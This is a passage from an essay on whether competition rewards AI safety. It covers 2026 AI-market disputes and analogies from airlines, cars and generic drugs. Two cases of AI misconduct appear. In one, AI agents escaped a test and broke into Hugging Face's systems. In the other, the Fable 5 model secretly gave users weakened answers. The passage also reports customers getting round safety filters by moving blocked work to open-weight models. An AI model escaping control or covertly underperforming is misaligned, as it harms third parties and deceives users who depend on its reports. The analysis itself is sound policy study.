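| March | 38.7% | 10% |
| April | 38.1% | 13.1% |

Apptopia put Claude's share at roughly 17 percent by early summer. Its share grew about two and a half times in March, after the dispute peaked. But it had grown at least as fast in February, and OpenAI didn't announce its deal until the very end of that month.

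Other things were helping Claude by then. In early February, Anthropic ran Super Bowl ads mocking OpenAI's decision to show ads in ChatGPT. EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS* cites a spokesperson as saying that Claude ranked 42nd in the App Store on February 8 and had been in the top ten nearly every day since. Apptopia's March brief credited Claude's success largely to better products and advertising campaigns, "not necessarily consumer support in the face of government scrutiny." The brief was written before the March figures were available, so its judgment covers only the start of the rise.

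The pace of ChatGPT's losses changed even less. Its share had fallen from 57 percent in August 2025 to 42 percent in February, or 2.5 percentage points a month, mostly to Gemini. It then fell by 3.3 points in March and 0.6 in April. Since the whole market grew by 5 percent in March, these shares imply that ChatGPT lost about 3 percent of its daily US users that month. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a survey in which a fifth of the 69 paying ChatGPT users said they would switch to a competitor if the price rose by 25 percent. People tend to overstate what they would do, but the gap between a fifth and 3 percent is wide.

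Many of Claude's new users seem to have kept using ChatGPT. The share of Claude's users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58.3 percent in January to 65.8 percent in May. It should have fallen if most of the newcomers had been boycotting ChatGPT. Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile users. Before the dispute, Fortune (2026) reported that one in five AI users already used several apps.

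*ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly users. *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* ("ChatGPT has lost half the market to Gemini and Claude") (Monavista Daily, 2026) cited Sensor Tower figures of 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. It blamed discontent with ChatGPT on its advertising.

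The daily data show a burst of switching that lasted at least several days. Apptopia's briefs do not separate people who joined that weekend from everyone else, so the monthly data do not show how many of Claude's later users came because of the dispute.

### The customers Anthropic lost

The same refusal drove other customers away. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions and found a supplier whose terms it would accept. It also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Booth reported that defense contractors were dropping the company's technology. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, replied that the designation applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts and so did not affect the vast majority of customers. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September.

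Anthropic could afford to lose its Pentagon contract. At the time, its revenue was running at nearly $20 billion a year, up from about $14 billion weeks before. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in one year, that would have been 1.4 percent of the lower figure. Losing contractors and other agencies as customers may have cost more. A developer that depended on government work would have faced a much harder choice, so Anthropic's survival is little evidence of whether a weaker company could have refused.

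### When filters block defenders

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had a more practical reason to change provider. In July 2026, AI agents broke into its systems. The agents turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted to use AI models to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. This meant submitting real attack commands. The hosted models that staff tried first had safeguards that blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

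Those models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai), on its own computers. Analysis that would usually take days took hours with AI.

In this case, the cause is clear. The customer wanted to buy, but a safeguard stopped it, so it went elsewhere and explained why. The safeguard was meant to protect third parties by keeping the model from helping attackers, but here it hindered a victim.

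But Hugging Face described moving one task and did not say it had closed its accounts. It was also unusually well placed to move, since it had the machines and expertise to run a large model itself. It mentioned a second benefit of moving, that no stolen credentials left its systems, so a company that cared only about privacy might have chosen a local model even if no filter had intervened. Hugging Face added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other defenders to have a capable local model ready before an attack.

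If they follow that advice, hosted developers will lose the blocked requests but keep most of the business, as they would with customers who use routing tools.

AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reported fears that such filters would push American customers toward Chinese developers. GLM-5.2 had climbed the usage charts on OpenRouter, and Zhipu's shares had risen nearly ninefold since January. But GLM-5.2 was also cheap and nearly as good at coding as its American rivals, and the incident was only a week old, so it could not have caused most of the rise in the shares.

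OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to its trusted access program, which gives approved users more freedom in security work. Such a program lets a developer keep a strict filter for unvetted users while loosening it for the customers it hinders most. It works less well for customers who find the application too burdensome. In November, techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) described how Claude found a security flaw in an engineer's own product before a safeguard interrupted the work. Applying to have the safeguard lifted would have meant waiting several business days, showing identity documents and giving up any exemption from data retention. The engineer finished the job with GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, on a European host.

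These two cases come from people whose work is especially likely to set off a cybersecurity filter. They show that people move real work to open-weight models because of false refusals, but not how much work they move.

### Complaints about Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user received a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions and admitted that some of the redirected requests were harmless.

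Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model also had a hidden restriction. When users asked for help with advanced AI development, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers without telling them. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. AI researchers and developers were furious, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that developers use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

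Anthropic apologized the next day and made the restriction visible, but kept it in place. Flagged requests would openly go to Opus 4.8, and according to Fortune (2026), software using the model would receive a reason for each refusal. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

The hidden limit caused an outcry out of proportion to the traffic it affected, probably because it made users doubt the other answers too. Users can respond to a visible refusal by trying another model, but when they know that some answers are secretly made worse, they can't tell whether a poor answer is deliberate or the best the model can do, so the model's ability becomes a credence quality. The episode suggests that customers will punish a provider for hiding a restriction they would otherwise tolerate, but the only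 punishment on record is complaints. Departures would also be hard to measure because the US government's intervention took Fable 5 off the market from June 12 to July 1.

The complaints had an effect. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Leading models lose share so quickly that a developer has good commercial reasons to release early with crude filters and refine them later. In August, a new classifier cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Users could then ask about lab results or symptoms, but questions about virology and drug design still went to a weaker model.

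Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* presented the release as a response to customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity filter. Some of this reduction came from greater precision, which doesn't harm outsiders. The rest came from a rule change that let the new model search for software vulnerabilities but not write the code to exploit them. That change is useful to defenders but may also help some attackers, so customers' wishes may have conflicted with the safety of third parties.

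Anthropic's president had argued that no customer asks for a less safe product. The summer's events support this only narrowly. Customers did not ask for a model that helps with weapons, but they did ask Anthropic to loosen the filters that block such help, because those filters also blocked their work.

Ordinary chatbot users complained too. *I used to love Claude* (Grush, 2026) describes Claude refusing to help with a short story about aliens who cast doubt on religious claims, then agreeing when given the same prompts in a new conversation. In a poll attached to the article, 36 percent of 168 voters said Claude had become too preachy, while 39 percent had noticed no problem. People who open an article with that title are unlikely to be a fair sample. Grush had also been thinking of leaving Claude for Gemini, but because Gemini was better value, not because of the refusal.

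### Gemini's falling rating

A similar dispute soon arose over Gemini. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) reported that after an update in late August, the app blocked harmless fiction and a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. It cited figures from the app tracker MWM, according to which the app's rating on Google's Play Store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars. The AI Downside is an anonymous website devoted to AI's faults, so these figures need confirmation from a stronger source.

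Even if the number is right, ratings measure how annoyed users are, not how many leave. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775 percent on the day of the boycott, but most of its users stayed. In October, Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. Most of that year came before the update, so the total does not show how many people left in September, but any losses were too small to keep the app from reaching a billion.

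Gemini also comes with Android phones and Google Search, and people may keep using an assistant already there even if they dislike its filters. A developer without that advantage might have lost more users over the same change.

### Business customers and data retention

Another of Fable 5's rules put the two kinds of safety in conflict, because it protected third parties by reducing the buyers' own privacy. Many companies had agreements for zero data retention, under which an AI provider stores none of their requests or the model's answers. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to keep all traffic for 30 days, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned business buyers that this overrode their earlier agreements. Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are spread over many requests and can be detected only by looking at those requests together.

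Some customers publicly supported Anthropic's 30-day data retention requirement. Anthropic's help page, copied in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, quoted approval from the security chiefs of the software company Databricks and the payments company Stripe, though Anthropic chose whom to quote. According to Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk*, Microsoft told its employees the day after the launch not to use Fable 5 for work, even though it resold the model to others. Mentat is an obscure source for such a major claim.

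Anthropic's rival OpenAI soon saw an opportunity. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI began testing a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends the company only a narrow warning signal, so that business customers can keep zero retention.

The next month, Anthropic announced its own answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers in industries such as banking and healthcare. The system keeps monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with zero retention, and Anthropic has since extended this arrangement to Fable 5.2.

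This is the most informative of the business cases because Anthropic changed the retention rule separately from the model's abilities. When Anthropic removed some privacy to protect outsiders, business customers objected, a competitor offered them the privacy they had lost, and Anthropic restored it for many of them within about three months. Their response fits the view that buyers pay for their own protection, as does Zou's finding that individual users would pay to keep human reviewers out of their conversations.

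Yet both companies kept trying to detect misuse and looked for ways to do it that would intrude less on the customer's privacy. That is a better result for outsiders than the simple example of the 3-cent safeguard would predict. Outsiders may still lose some protection, because under Anthropic's new system the customer by default does any human review itself. That should work when a thief has stolen a customer's account, because the customer wants to know. If the customer's own management is misusing the model, only the automated monitoring is left to guard against it.

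The case also shows why surveys on whether companies value "safety" or "security" are hard to interpret. A bank might answer yes and mean that no outsider should ever hold its data, in which case Anthropic's rule would appeal to it less. To measure demand for third-party safety, researchers would have to ask buyers how much they would pay, or how much privacy they would give up, for a safeguard that did not benefit them.

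### Safety or coding ability

Anthropic is much stronger among businesses than among consumers, and its executives have credited this partly to trust. But the timing of its growth suggests that its models' abilities mattered at least as much. Axios linked its swift adoption by businesses to several product launches before the Pentagon dispute. Tech Issues Today reported that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had reached a revenue rate of $1 billion a year within six months. When Anthropic introduced Fable 5, it cited Stripe's report that the model had taken a day to finish a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months.

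The consumer boycott cannot explain much of the growth either. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by about $6 billion in the weeks around the dispute. At $20 a month, that would take 25 million new subscriptions.

Safety may still have contributed. A coding agent can change a company's files and run programs on its machines, so a buyer has good reason to care whether it follows instructions hidden in a web page or ignores its user's limits. Anthropic reported that the model behind Fable 5.1 resisted hidden instructions better than any of its earlier models on an outside test. For such a product, safety that protects the buyer is part of doing the job well, so sales figures cannot separate the effect of safety from that of performance.

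Buying a model doesn't show that a customer values third-party safety. At its launch, Fable 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had made generally available, and its filters were stricter than the company considered ideal. Businesses may have bought it for its capability and put up with the filters, and customers' requests over the following months suggest that many did.

Better data could distinguish between these explanations. If coding ability drives Anthropic's growth, the gains should be concentrated among companies that write a lot of software, and should shrink when a rival's model is better at coding. If trust drives it, banks and hospitals should choose Claude even for tasks such as summarizing documents, where cheaper models do about as well.

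## What airlines and cars show about safety under competition

The disputes of 2026 tested AI customers for only a few months, but airlines and carmakers have competed for decades. Failures in both industries are easy to see, and governments set minimum safety standards for both, so these industries show how competition affects safety when conditions are fairly favorable to it.

### Airline safety after deregulation

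Until 1978, the US government controlled airlines' fares and routes. Airlines could not undercut each other, so they competed on service, and *Plane Crashes and Public Policy* (2016) counts safety as an implicit part of that service. After deregulation, they competed more on price and convenience, and low-cost airlines such as Southwest pushed their rivals to cut costs. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to set safety rules and inspect airlines.

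Airline accidents became rarer after deregulation, though they should have become more common if price competition had made safety unaffordable. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991), a review of the research, reports that accidents per million flights were 54 percent lower in the decade after deregulation than in the decade before. Accident rates had been falling since the 1950s, and Rose found no significant change in the trend after 1978.

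Safety might have improved even faster without price competition, so researchers also looked at what caused the accidents. If airlines had skimped on maintenance, equipment failures should have caused more of them. But at the larger established airlines, accidents that began with an equipment failure fell 71 percent, more than accidents overall. Another study Rose reviewed followed 42 jet engines. Airlines waited longer between overhauls after deregulation, but the engines were no more likely to shut down in use, so some of the earlier maintenance was probably unnecessary.

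Better aircraft made all airlines safer during these years. Shared accident investigation also helped, because the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, publishes the causes of crashes and every airline can learn from its rivals' accidents. These improvements overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The effect of regulation is a little easier to see. In 1978, the FAA tightened its rules on training, maintenance and equipment for commuter airlines, which fly small planes on short routes. Their rate of passenger deaths then fell by more than half, mostly because they had fewer accidents of the kinds the rules addressed. But accidents at the large airlines, which these rules did not cover, also fell by about half, so the rules may not explain all of the commuter airlines' improvement.

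Deregulation also let in new airlines, whose records test the argument by Jagadeesan and colleagues that newcomers can take more risks because they attract less scrutiny. From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of death was one in 870,000 flights on 19 new jet airlines and one in 11.8 million on established ones. But only three of the 19 had a fatal crash, and most studies of all accidents, fatal or not, found the newcomers no worse. One found that they had about half the accident rate of established airlines, perhaps because the FAA watched newly certified airlines closely. Savage adds in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that airlines entering in the early 1990s did have worse records.

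### Profits and accidents

Even if the whole industry became safer, its least profitable airlines could have fallen behind. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, examined this with data on 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. The average airline had only 1.3 accidents a year, so Rose used a Poisson model, a standard method for counting rare events. If an airline makes *D* flights in a year, its expected number of accidents is

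*D* × exp(*b*₀ + *b*₁*m* + …).

Here *m* is the airline's operating margin, its profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue. The other terms account for differences between airlines, such as flight length and experience, and for changes that affected every airline in a given year. Rose used the previous year's margin because a crash can reduce profits.

The estimate of *b*₁ was about −0.97, so an extra percentage point of margin went with about 1 percent fewer accidents. A 7.6-point increase, roughly the typical variation among airlines, would lower the accident rate from 3.42 to 3.17 per million flights. This estimate is imprecise, but the effect became larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years. That makes it less likely that the link arose because some airlines had managers who were good at both profit and safety.

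The result supports the argument that thin margins threaten safety, but the effect is small compared with the long-term drop in accidents. If accidents rise 1 percent for each percentage point of margin lost, an airline's margin would have to fall by about 80 points to cancel that 54 percent drop.

Among the smallest airlines in the sample, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 2 to 3 percent fewer accidents, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect. Rose suggests this may be because the FAA watches the largest airlines more closely, or because they can borrow more easily when profits are low.

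Later studies partly support this finding. Savage describes a study of 30 US airlines from 1980 to 2002 that had very similar results. But in a study of 120 Canadian airlines, small airlines with higher margins had more accidents, while those that spent more on maintenance had fewer. An airline can raise its margin by neglecting maintenance, so high profits don't always mean it can afford to be careful. Research at Brigham Young University on 133 US airlines found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Managers may be most tempted to cut spending on safety when a small saving would let them meet a profit target.

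All these airlines had to meet legal minimum standards, which limited how much they could cut. Most AI safety measures are still voluntary, so a fall in profit margins could do more harm in AI. If the pattern by size also holds for AI, the danger is greatest at small developers that few people watch.

### What a crash costs an airline

Airlines are insured against most of the direct costs of a crash, but not against losing customers. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, asked whether that risk is large enough to keep airlines careful. They compared share prices and passenger numbers after crashes with the levels expected had there been no crash.

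Airlines lost an average of 1.3 percent of their stock market value on the first trading day after a fatal accident, and 1.5 percent over two days, across 62 such accidents with passengers on board between 1962 and 1985. That was about $12 million in 1990 dollars. Before deregulation, crashes had almost no effect on demand. After 13 crashes between 1978 and 1985, airlines lost the equivalent of 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic, or about 1 percent of a year's, though the estimate was only marginally statistically significant. Borenstein and Zimmerman concluded that the loss in share value was small compared with the total cost of a crash to society.

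Hörner's theory that competition keeps sellers careful depends on disappointed customers moving to a rival. Passengers reacted more after deregulation, but rival airlines gained almost nothing, so the few who stayed away seem mostly to have stopped flying for a while.

Mitchell and Maloney (1989) compared 34 crashes that involved pilot error with 22 in which the airline was not at fault in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*. After the pilot-error crashes, airlines lost about 2.3 percent of their value in two days, or $31 million in 1990 dollars. After the other crashes, the loss was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Rose points out that the difference between the groups could also be due to chance, so the study is only weak evidence that investors punish fault.

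Mitchell and Maloney also found that insurers charged airlines more after an at-fault crash. The increases totaled about $10 million, between a third and a half of the loss in share value. Higher premiums give an airline a reason to be careful even if passengers never learn who was to blame. Insurers also care about less serious failures. AIN (2026), an aviation news service, reports that fatalities are at historic lows but hard landings, ground collisions and similar incidents have become much more expensive. Such incidents are common enough for an insurer to notice a careless airline before it has a fatal crash.

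The largest market penalty that Rose describes followed the 1979 crash of a DC-10 in Chicago, which killed 273 people. The plane's manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10 percent of its market value in four days, and a further 10 percent when the FAA grounded every DC-10. Yet a study of 18 routes found no systematic change in passengers' use of DC-10s between the six months before the crash and the six months after. When another DC-10 crashed in 1989, a third of the passengers who would normally have booked one avoided it during the first two weeks, but bookings were nearly back to normal within two months. Investors may have worried more about what the FAA would do than about losing passengers.

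Passengers who care about safety may still react mildly to a crash. They expect even a careful airline to crash occasionally, so they may learn little from a single crash. As Rose notes, passengers might abandon an airline that they knew had become careless, and fear of this might stop airlines from becoming careless.

### Why airlines rarely advertise safety

Savage finds little sign that some airlines offer exceptional safety at a high price while others offer less for a lower fare, as Shaked and Sutton's theory suggests they should. Mainstream airlines in the same region have statistically indistinguishable safety records, and they rarely mention safety in their advertising. An airline that spent more on safety could not easily prove the difference to passengers, so it could not charge them for it.

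Advertising safety could also remind people that planes crash. In Taiwan, a crash reduced monthly traffic for the airline involved by about 22 percent for two and a half months, and reduced other airlines' traffic by 5 percent. Airlines therefore have some reason to help each other prevent crashes and little reason to call a rival dangerous.

Savage thinks passengers can recognize a notoriously unsafe airline even if they cannot rank the others. If so, a good safety record keeps an airline in business but gives passengers little reason to choose it over another mainstream airline.

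### How AI differs from air travel

Like air passengers, AI customers cannot judge the risk of a rare disaster for themselves, and a disaster at one developer could frighten every developer's customers. But a plane crash becomes public within hours and kills the airline's own customers and crew. The victims of a cyberattack planned with an AI model mostly have no connection to the model's developer, and investigators may never learn which model the attacker used.

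Airlines also need a government certificate before they can carry passengers. Inspectors check them afterward, independent investigators study their crashes, and insurers use decades of claims to set prices. With all of this in place, flying became safer despite price competition. AI developers face much less of it, so the airlines' record supports building such institutions more than it supports relying on competition without them.

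### Ford's 1956 safety campaign

Carmakers have advertised safety more openly than airlines. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history for the US Department of Transportation, describes an early attempt by Ford to do so. Ford's 1956 models came with stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to collapse slowly in a crash, and buyers could add seat belts and padding. Ford set aside about a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget to promote safety. In live television demonstrations, a crane lifted a car by its seat belt.

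Chevrolet pulled ahead in sales that winter, and by March Ford had introduced new advertisements without the safety theme. According to the museum The Henry Ford, many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell." Curbside Classic's *1956 Ford Customline* attributes this remark to the company's head, Henry Ford II: "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." Robert McNamara was the executive behind the campaign.

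Ronan disputes this conclusion. Ford's car sales fell by 25.5 percent in 1956, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6 percent, and Ford's market share rose from 27.6 to 28.4 percent. Chevrolet had restyled its cars that year, while Ford's had hardly changed. By Ford's count, one buyer in seven ordered seat belts and 45 percent ordered padding. By comparison, only 4 percent had ordered power steering and 25 percent automatic transmission in the first year each was offered. The demand for belts surprised Ford, which needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to much smaller orders.

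These figures are good evidence that the campaign did not ruin Ford's sales. They are weaker evidence that it increased them, because nobody knows how the same cars would have sold without it, and six buyers in seven declined the belts. The campaign also affected competitors. General Motors had said it would not offer seat belts, but made them an option by late 1955. This fits the second view, which predicts that rivals will copy a safety feature when customers start to want it.

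Competitors may also have helped end the campaign. Ronan cites the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's account that General Motors executives pressed Ford's leaders to stop, because talk of crashes could put people off buying any car. The worry resembles airlines' reluctance to advertise safety.

Buyers who did want seat belts had trouble telling good ones from bad. There was no binding standard, and when Consumers Union, a product-testing organization, tested 39 brands in 1956, 26 failed. Belts that failed could tear or come loose in a crash. The failures included belts that carmakers sold as options on Chevrolets and Pontiacs.

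### Standards and crash tests

In 1959, Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt and let other carmakers use the patent, so the belt protected people in other cars too. Volvo still built its brand on safety, which suggests that a firm can share a safety invention without losing its reputation. An AI developer that publishes a good method for testing models could hope for the same. But Volvo has remained a small carmaker, so its example shows only that safety can support a business, which is a weaker claim than that it wins most of the market.

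Congress authorized federal safety standards for cars in 1966, and new cars had to have seat belts from 1968, but most people did not wear them. Arnould and Grabowski (1981), in *Auto Safety Regulation*, put belt use at less than 20 percent. The government then required protection that worked without any effort from the driver, either automatic belts or airbags.

The government began publishing crash test results for individual car models in the late 1970s. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, later added its own ratings, and in 2012 it introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Carmakers changed their designs to do well in this test. In 2016, the institute tried the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side, and only one did well enough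 to earn that rating on both sides.

That result is strong evidence that ratings affect design, but also that carmakers may improve only what the test measures. The institute responded by rating the passenger's side as well. Published AI safety tests could have the same effect. Developers might train models to refuse the requests in a well-known test, and those models might still comply with similar requests outside it.

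### What buyers paid for airbags

Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2012), in *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life*, estimated what an airbag was worth to buyers by comparing used cars of the same model made just before and just after airbags were added. In 1991, a driver's airbag added between $2,000 and $8,000 to the price, in 2010 dollars. It prevented about 20 deaths a year for every million cars. Over ten years, that reduces the risk of death by one in 5,000, so someone who pays $2,000 for it values a life at $10 million. Their later version (2015) gives a median value of $9 million to $11 million per life.

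The price premium for airbags fell as they became more common. By the early 2000s it was negative, and a sizable share of buyers seemed to prefer a car without airbags. Rohlfs and colleagues think these buyers probably distrusted the technology. News reports in 1996 and 1997 had described the danger airbags posed to young children and short drivers.

Mannering and Winston (1995) argue in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s* that carmakers installed airbags because customers would pay for them, and that customers became more willing to pay as they heard about other people's experiences. *The Rough Road To Air Bags*, in Invention & Technology, describes a head-on collision in Virginia in March 1990 between two Chryslers, each with an airbag. The cars collided at a combined speed of 70 miles per hour, and both drivers walked away with minor injuries.

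The law also mattered. Airbags were rare until federal rules required either airbags or automatic belts in all new cars from the 1990 model year. Chrysler said that regulation was the main reason it decided to install airbags throughout its range. But carmakers could have met the rule with automatic belts, which customers liked less, and many installed airbags before a later law made them compulsory. Regulation made carmakers add some form of protection, and customers' preferences helped lead many of them to choose airbags.

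Safety became easier to sell once people could see that it worked and the law had set a minimum. Neither was strictly necessary, since Ford sold seat belts in 1956 without a legal standard. But Ford could drop its campaign within months. Once the law required airbags, carmakers had to keep installing them even when their advertising changed.

### People outside the car

A buyer pays for an airbag to protect the people in the car. A softer hood or a lower front end mostly protects pedestrians, so the third view predicts that carmakers will be slower to provide it. American regulation fits that prediction. Seat belts became compulsory in 1968, but the US safety agency did not propose a standard for how hard a car's hood may strike a pedestrian's head until September 2024. American pedestrian deaths rose by about 80 percent between 2009 and 2022. Larger vehicles are only one of the suspected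 causes, but their extra weight protects occupants partly at the expense of the people they hit, so the two kinds of safety can conflict.

Europe acted earlier to protect pedestrians. Euro NCAP, a crash-testing program backed by governments and consumer groups, has tested cars for pedestrian protection since 1997, and European law began to require that protection in 2005. At first Euro NCAP published the pedestrian score separately, so a car could earn top marks for protecting its occupants while doing badly at protecting pedestrians. In 2009, it combined the scores into one overall rating with a minimum for each part. A carmaker that wanted to advertise five stars then had to protect pedestrians too, even if its customers cared only about their own safety.

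AI developers could face similar pressure if business customers relied on a single safety rating that covered both data leaks and help with cyberattacks. A bank that demanded a top rating to protect itself would also reward the developer for protecting people who aren't its customers. As with cars, testers can examine a model before customers buy it. But attackers change their methods, unlike the concrete barrier in a crash test, so an AI rating would need frequent updates. It would also have less influence over who uses unsafe products, because people can get an open-weight model just by downloading it, whereas a car that fails a legal standard has to be built, sold and registered before it can endanger anyone on the road.

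## What generic drugs, software and restaurants show about hidden quality

Harm from a badly made drug is easier to miss than a plane or car crash, because the patients were already ill and might have got worse anyway. Generic drugs are copies of drugs whose patents have expired. As with interchangeable AI models, buyers treat rival products as the same and choose mostly on price. Generics make up about 90 percent of US prescriptions, according to *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns* (Roy, 2026).

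### Why generic drugs run short

By early 2010, inspectors had found sterility problems at two companies that made propofol, an anesthetic. Both stopped production, and the one remaining company could not meet demand. In 2011, 251 medically necessary drugs ran short in the United States, most of them injections.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later studied 163 drugs that first ran short between 2013 and 2017. Its report, *Drug Shortages* (2019), links 62 percent of the shortages to manufacturing or quality problems, 12 percent to unexpected demand and 5 percent to natural disasters. Twum's *An Update on CDER's Quality Management Maturity Program* (2026) reports that quality problems and manufacturing delays were still the largest cause in 2022 to 2024, at 42 percent of new shortages. A shortage often means that the company had neglected a production line for years, but it is not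 quite the same as a safety failure, since closing a contaminated line protects patients.

For about half of the 163 drugs, the FDA concluded that manufacturers may have had too little financial reason to invest. Revenue from these drugs had been falling by 12.9 percent a year, compared with 3.3 percent for similar drugs that did not run short. The other half showed no such decline, so shrinking revenue explains only some of the shortages.

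Janet Woodcock and Marta Wosinska, then senior FDA officials, explained the shortages in economic terms in *Economic and Technological Drivers of Generic Sterile Injectable Drug Shortages* (2013). Policy & Medicine's *FDA Drug Shortages* quotes them as tracing the shortages to "the inability of the market to observe and reward quality." Hospitals assumed that any drug on the market was good enough, so manufacturers competed on price and saved on maintenance, testing and supervision. Inspectors found glass, metal, bacteria and mold in supposedly sterile products. Some factories had been running since the 1960s, and their production lines ran around the clock with few upgrades.

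Woodcock and Wosinska also compared generic injections with brand-name ones, which usually earn more. Of 900 applications to sell generic injections between 2000 and 2011, only 11 (about 1 percent) named more than one factory for the finished drug, compared with almost 20 percent of brand-name applications. The gap is consistent with thin margins discouraging spending on reliability, though brand-name companies also differ from generic ones in other ways.

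When thin margins drive some sellers out of a market, prices may not rise enough for the rest to pay for better quality, as generic drugs show. Many sellers left, and 40 percent of generic drugs came to have a single manufacturer. Yet the price rose by at least half and stayed up for six months in only 18 percent of the shortages that the FDA studied. On average, three other companies already had permission to sell the drug that was running short and chose not to. Drug companies need regulators' approval to change factories or suppliers, and expanding a plant can take years. AI developers can rent more computers much faster, so their market may adjust sooner.

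### Why passing inspection earned no premium

Every drug factory that supplies the United States must meet the FDA's manufacturing standards. Inspectors look for violations but do not measure how far a factory exceeds the minimum. A hospital therefore knows that two rival drugs are both legal but has almost no information for comparing their quality. It usually cannot even find out which factory made them. *We Know Where Our Food and Clothes Are Made* (Nixdorf, Cenziper and colleagues, 2026) reports that when FDA inspectors find unsanitary conditions at a factory, the agency blacks out the names of the drugs made there.

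The standard may even have reduced the reward for quality by reassuring buyers that they didn't need to look further. A careful company and its careless rival have the same approval, so the cheaper one wins the contract. Without a standard, the careful company could at least have warned hospitals about its rival.

Drug factories that meet the minimum standard still differ widely in how well they manage quality. The FDA has been testing a system for scoring this, and in the first group of nine factories, one scored between 2.2 and 2.7 out of 5 in every area while another scored between 4.4 and 4.9. All nine volunteered and needed a clean inspection record to take part, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *QMM*. But Twum identifies the factories only by letter, so a hospital can't use the scores to choose a supplier.

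Publishing the names might not be enough either. Brookings (2023) points out that hospitals cannot see quality and do not bear the full harm when a shortage hurts patients. So even a hospital that could see how well a factory was maintained might pay only for its own share of the benefit, like the customers offered the 3-cent safeguard.

Contracts could compensate for this by fining a manufacturer that fails to deliver, but the FDA found these clauses generally weak. Some contracts let the buyer's purchasing group leave if another manufacturer offers a lower price, so a manufacturer that spends money on its factory risks losing the contract before it recovers that money.

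Regulators also struggle to punish a factory whose products people need. Woodcock and Wosinska warned that if companies expect leniency whenever a drug is scarce, they will invest less in quality. *Threat in Your Medicine Cabinet* (Hwang, 2025) describes how the FDA barred foreign factories from the US market for serious violations, then exempted some of their drugs from the ban. At least 22 factories received such exemptions over a dozen years. An AI regulator could face the same dilemma with a developer whose models run in thousands of hospitals and banks.

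### Whether cheaper factories make worse drugs

For a long time, researchers could not test whether price pressure made generic drugs more dangerous, because they did not know where each drug was made. *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (2025), by In Joon Noh and colleagues, used drug labels to find out. According to a news release from the Kelley School of Business, the study covered 2,443 drugs and matched American-made ones with equivalents from emerging economies, almost always India. The matched drugs had the same active ingredient and form, and patients took them in the same way. After adjusting for sales volume and other differences, the researchers found 54 percent more reports of hospitalization, disability or death for the Indian drugs.

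Older drugs accounted for this result. They are usually the cheapest and face the most price competition, so the pattern fits the view that price competition lowers hidden quality. Drug Discovery and Development's *Price Competition for Generic Drugs Linked to Increase in Manufacturing-Related Recalls* (2018) describes an earlier study consistent with this view, in which strong price competition was associated with more recalls for manufacturing faults.

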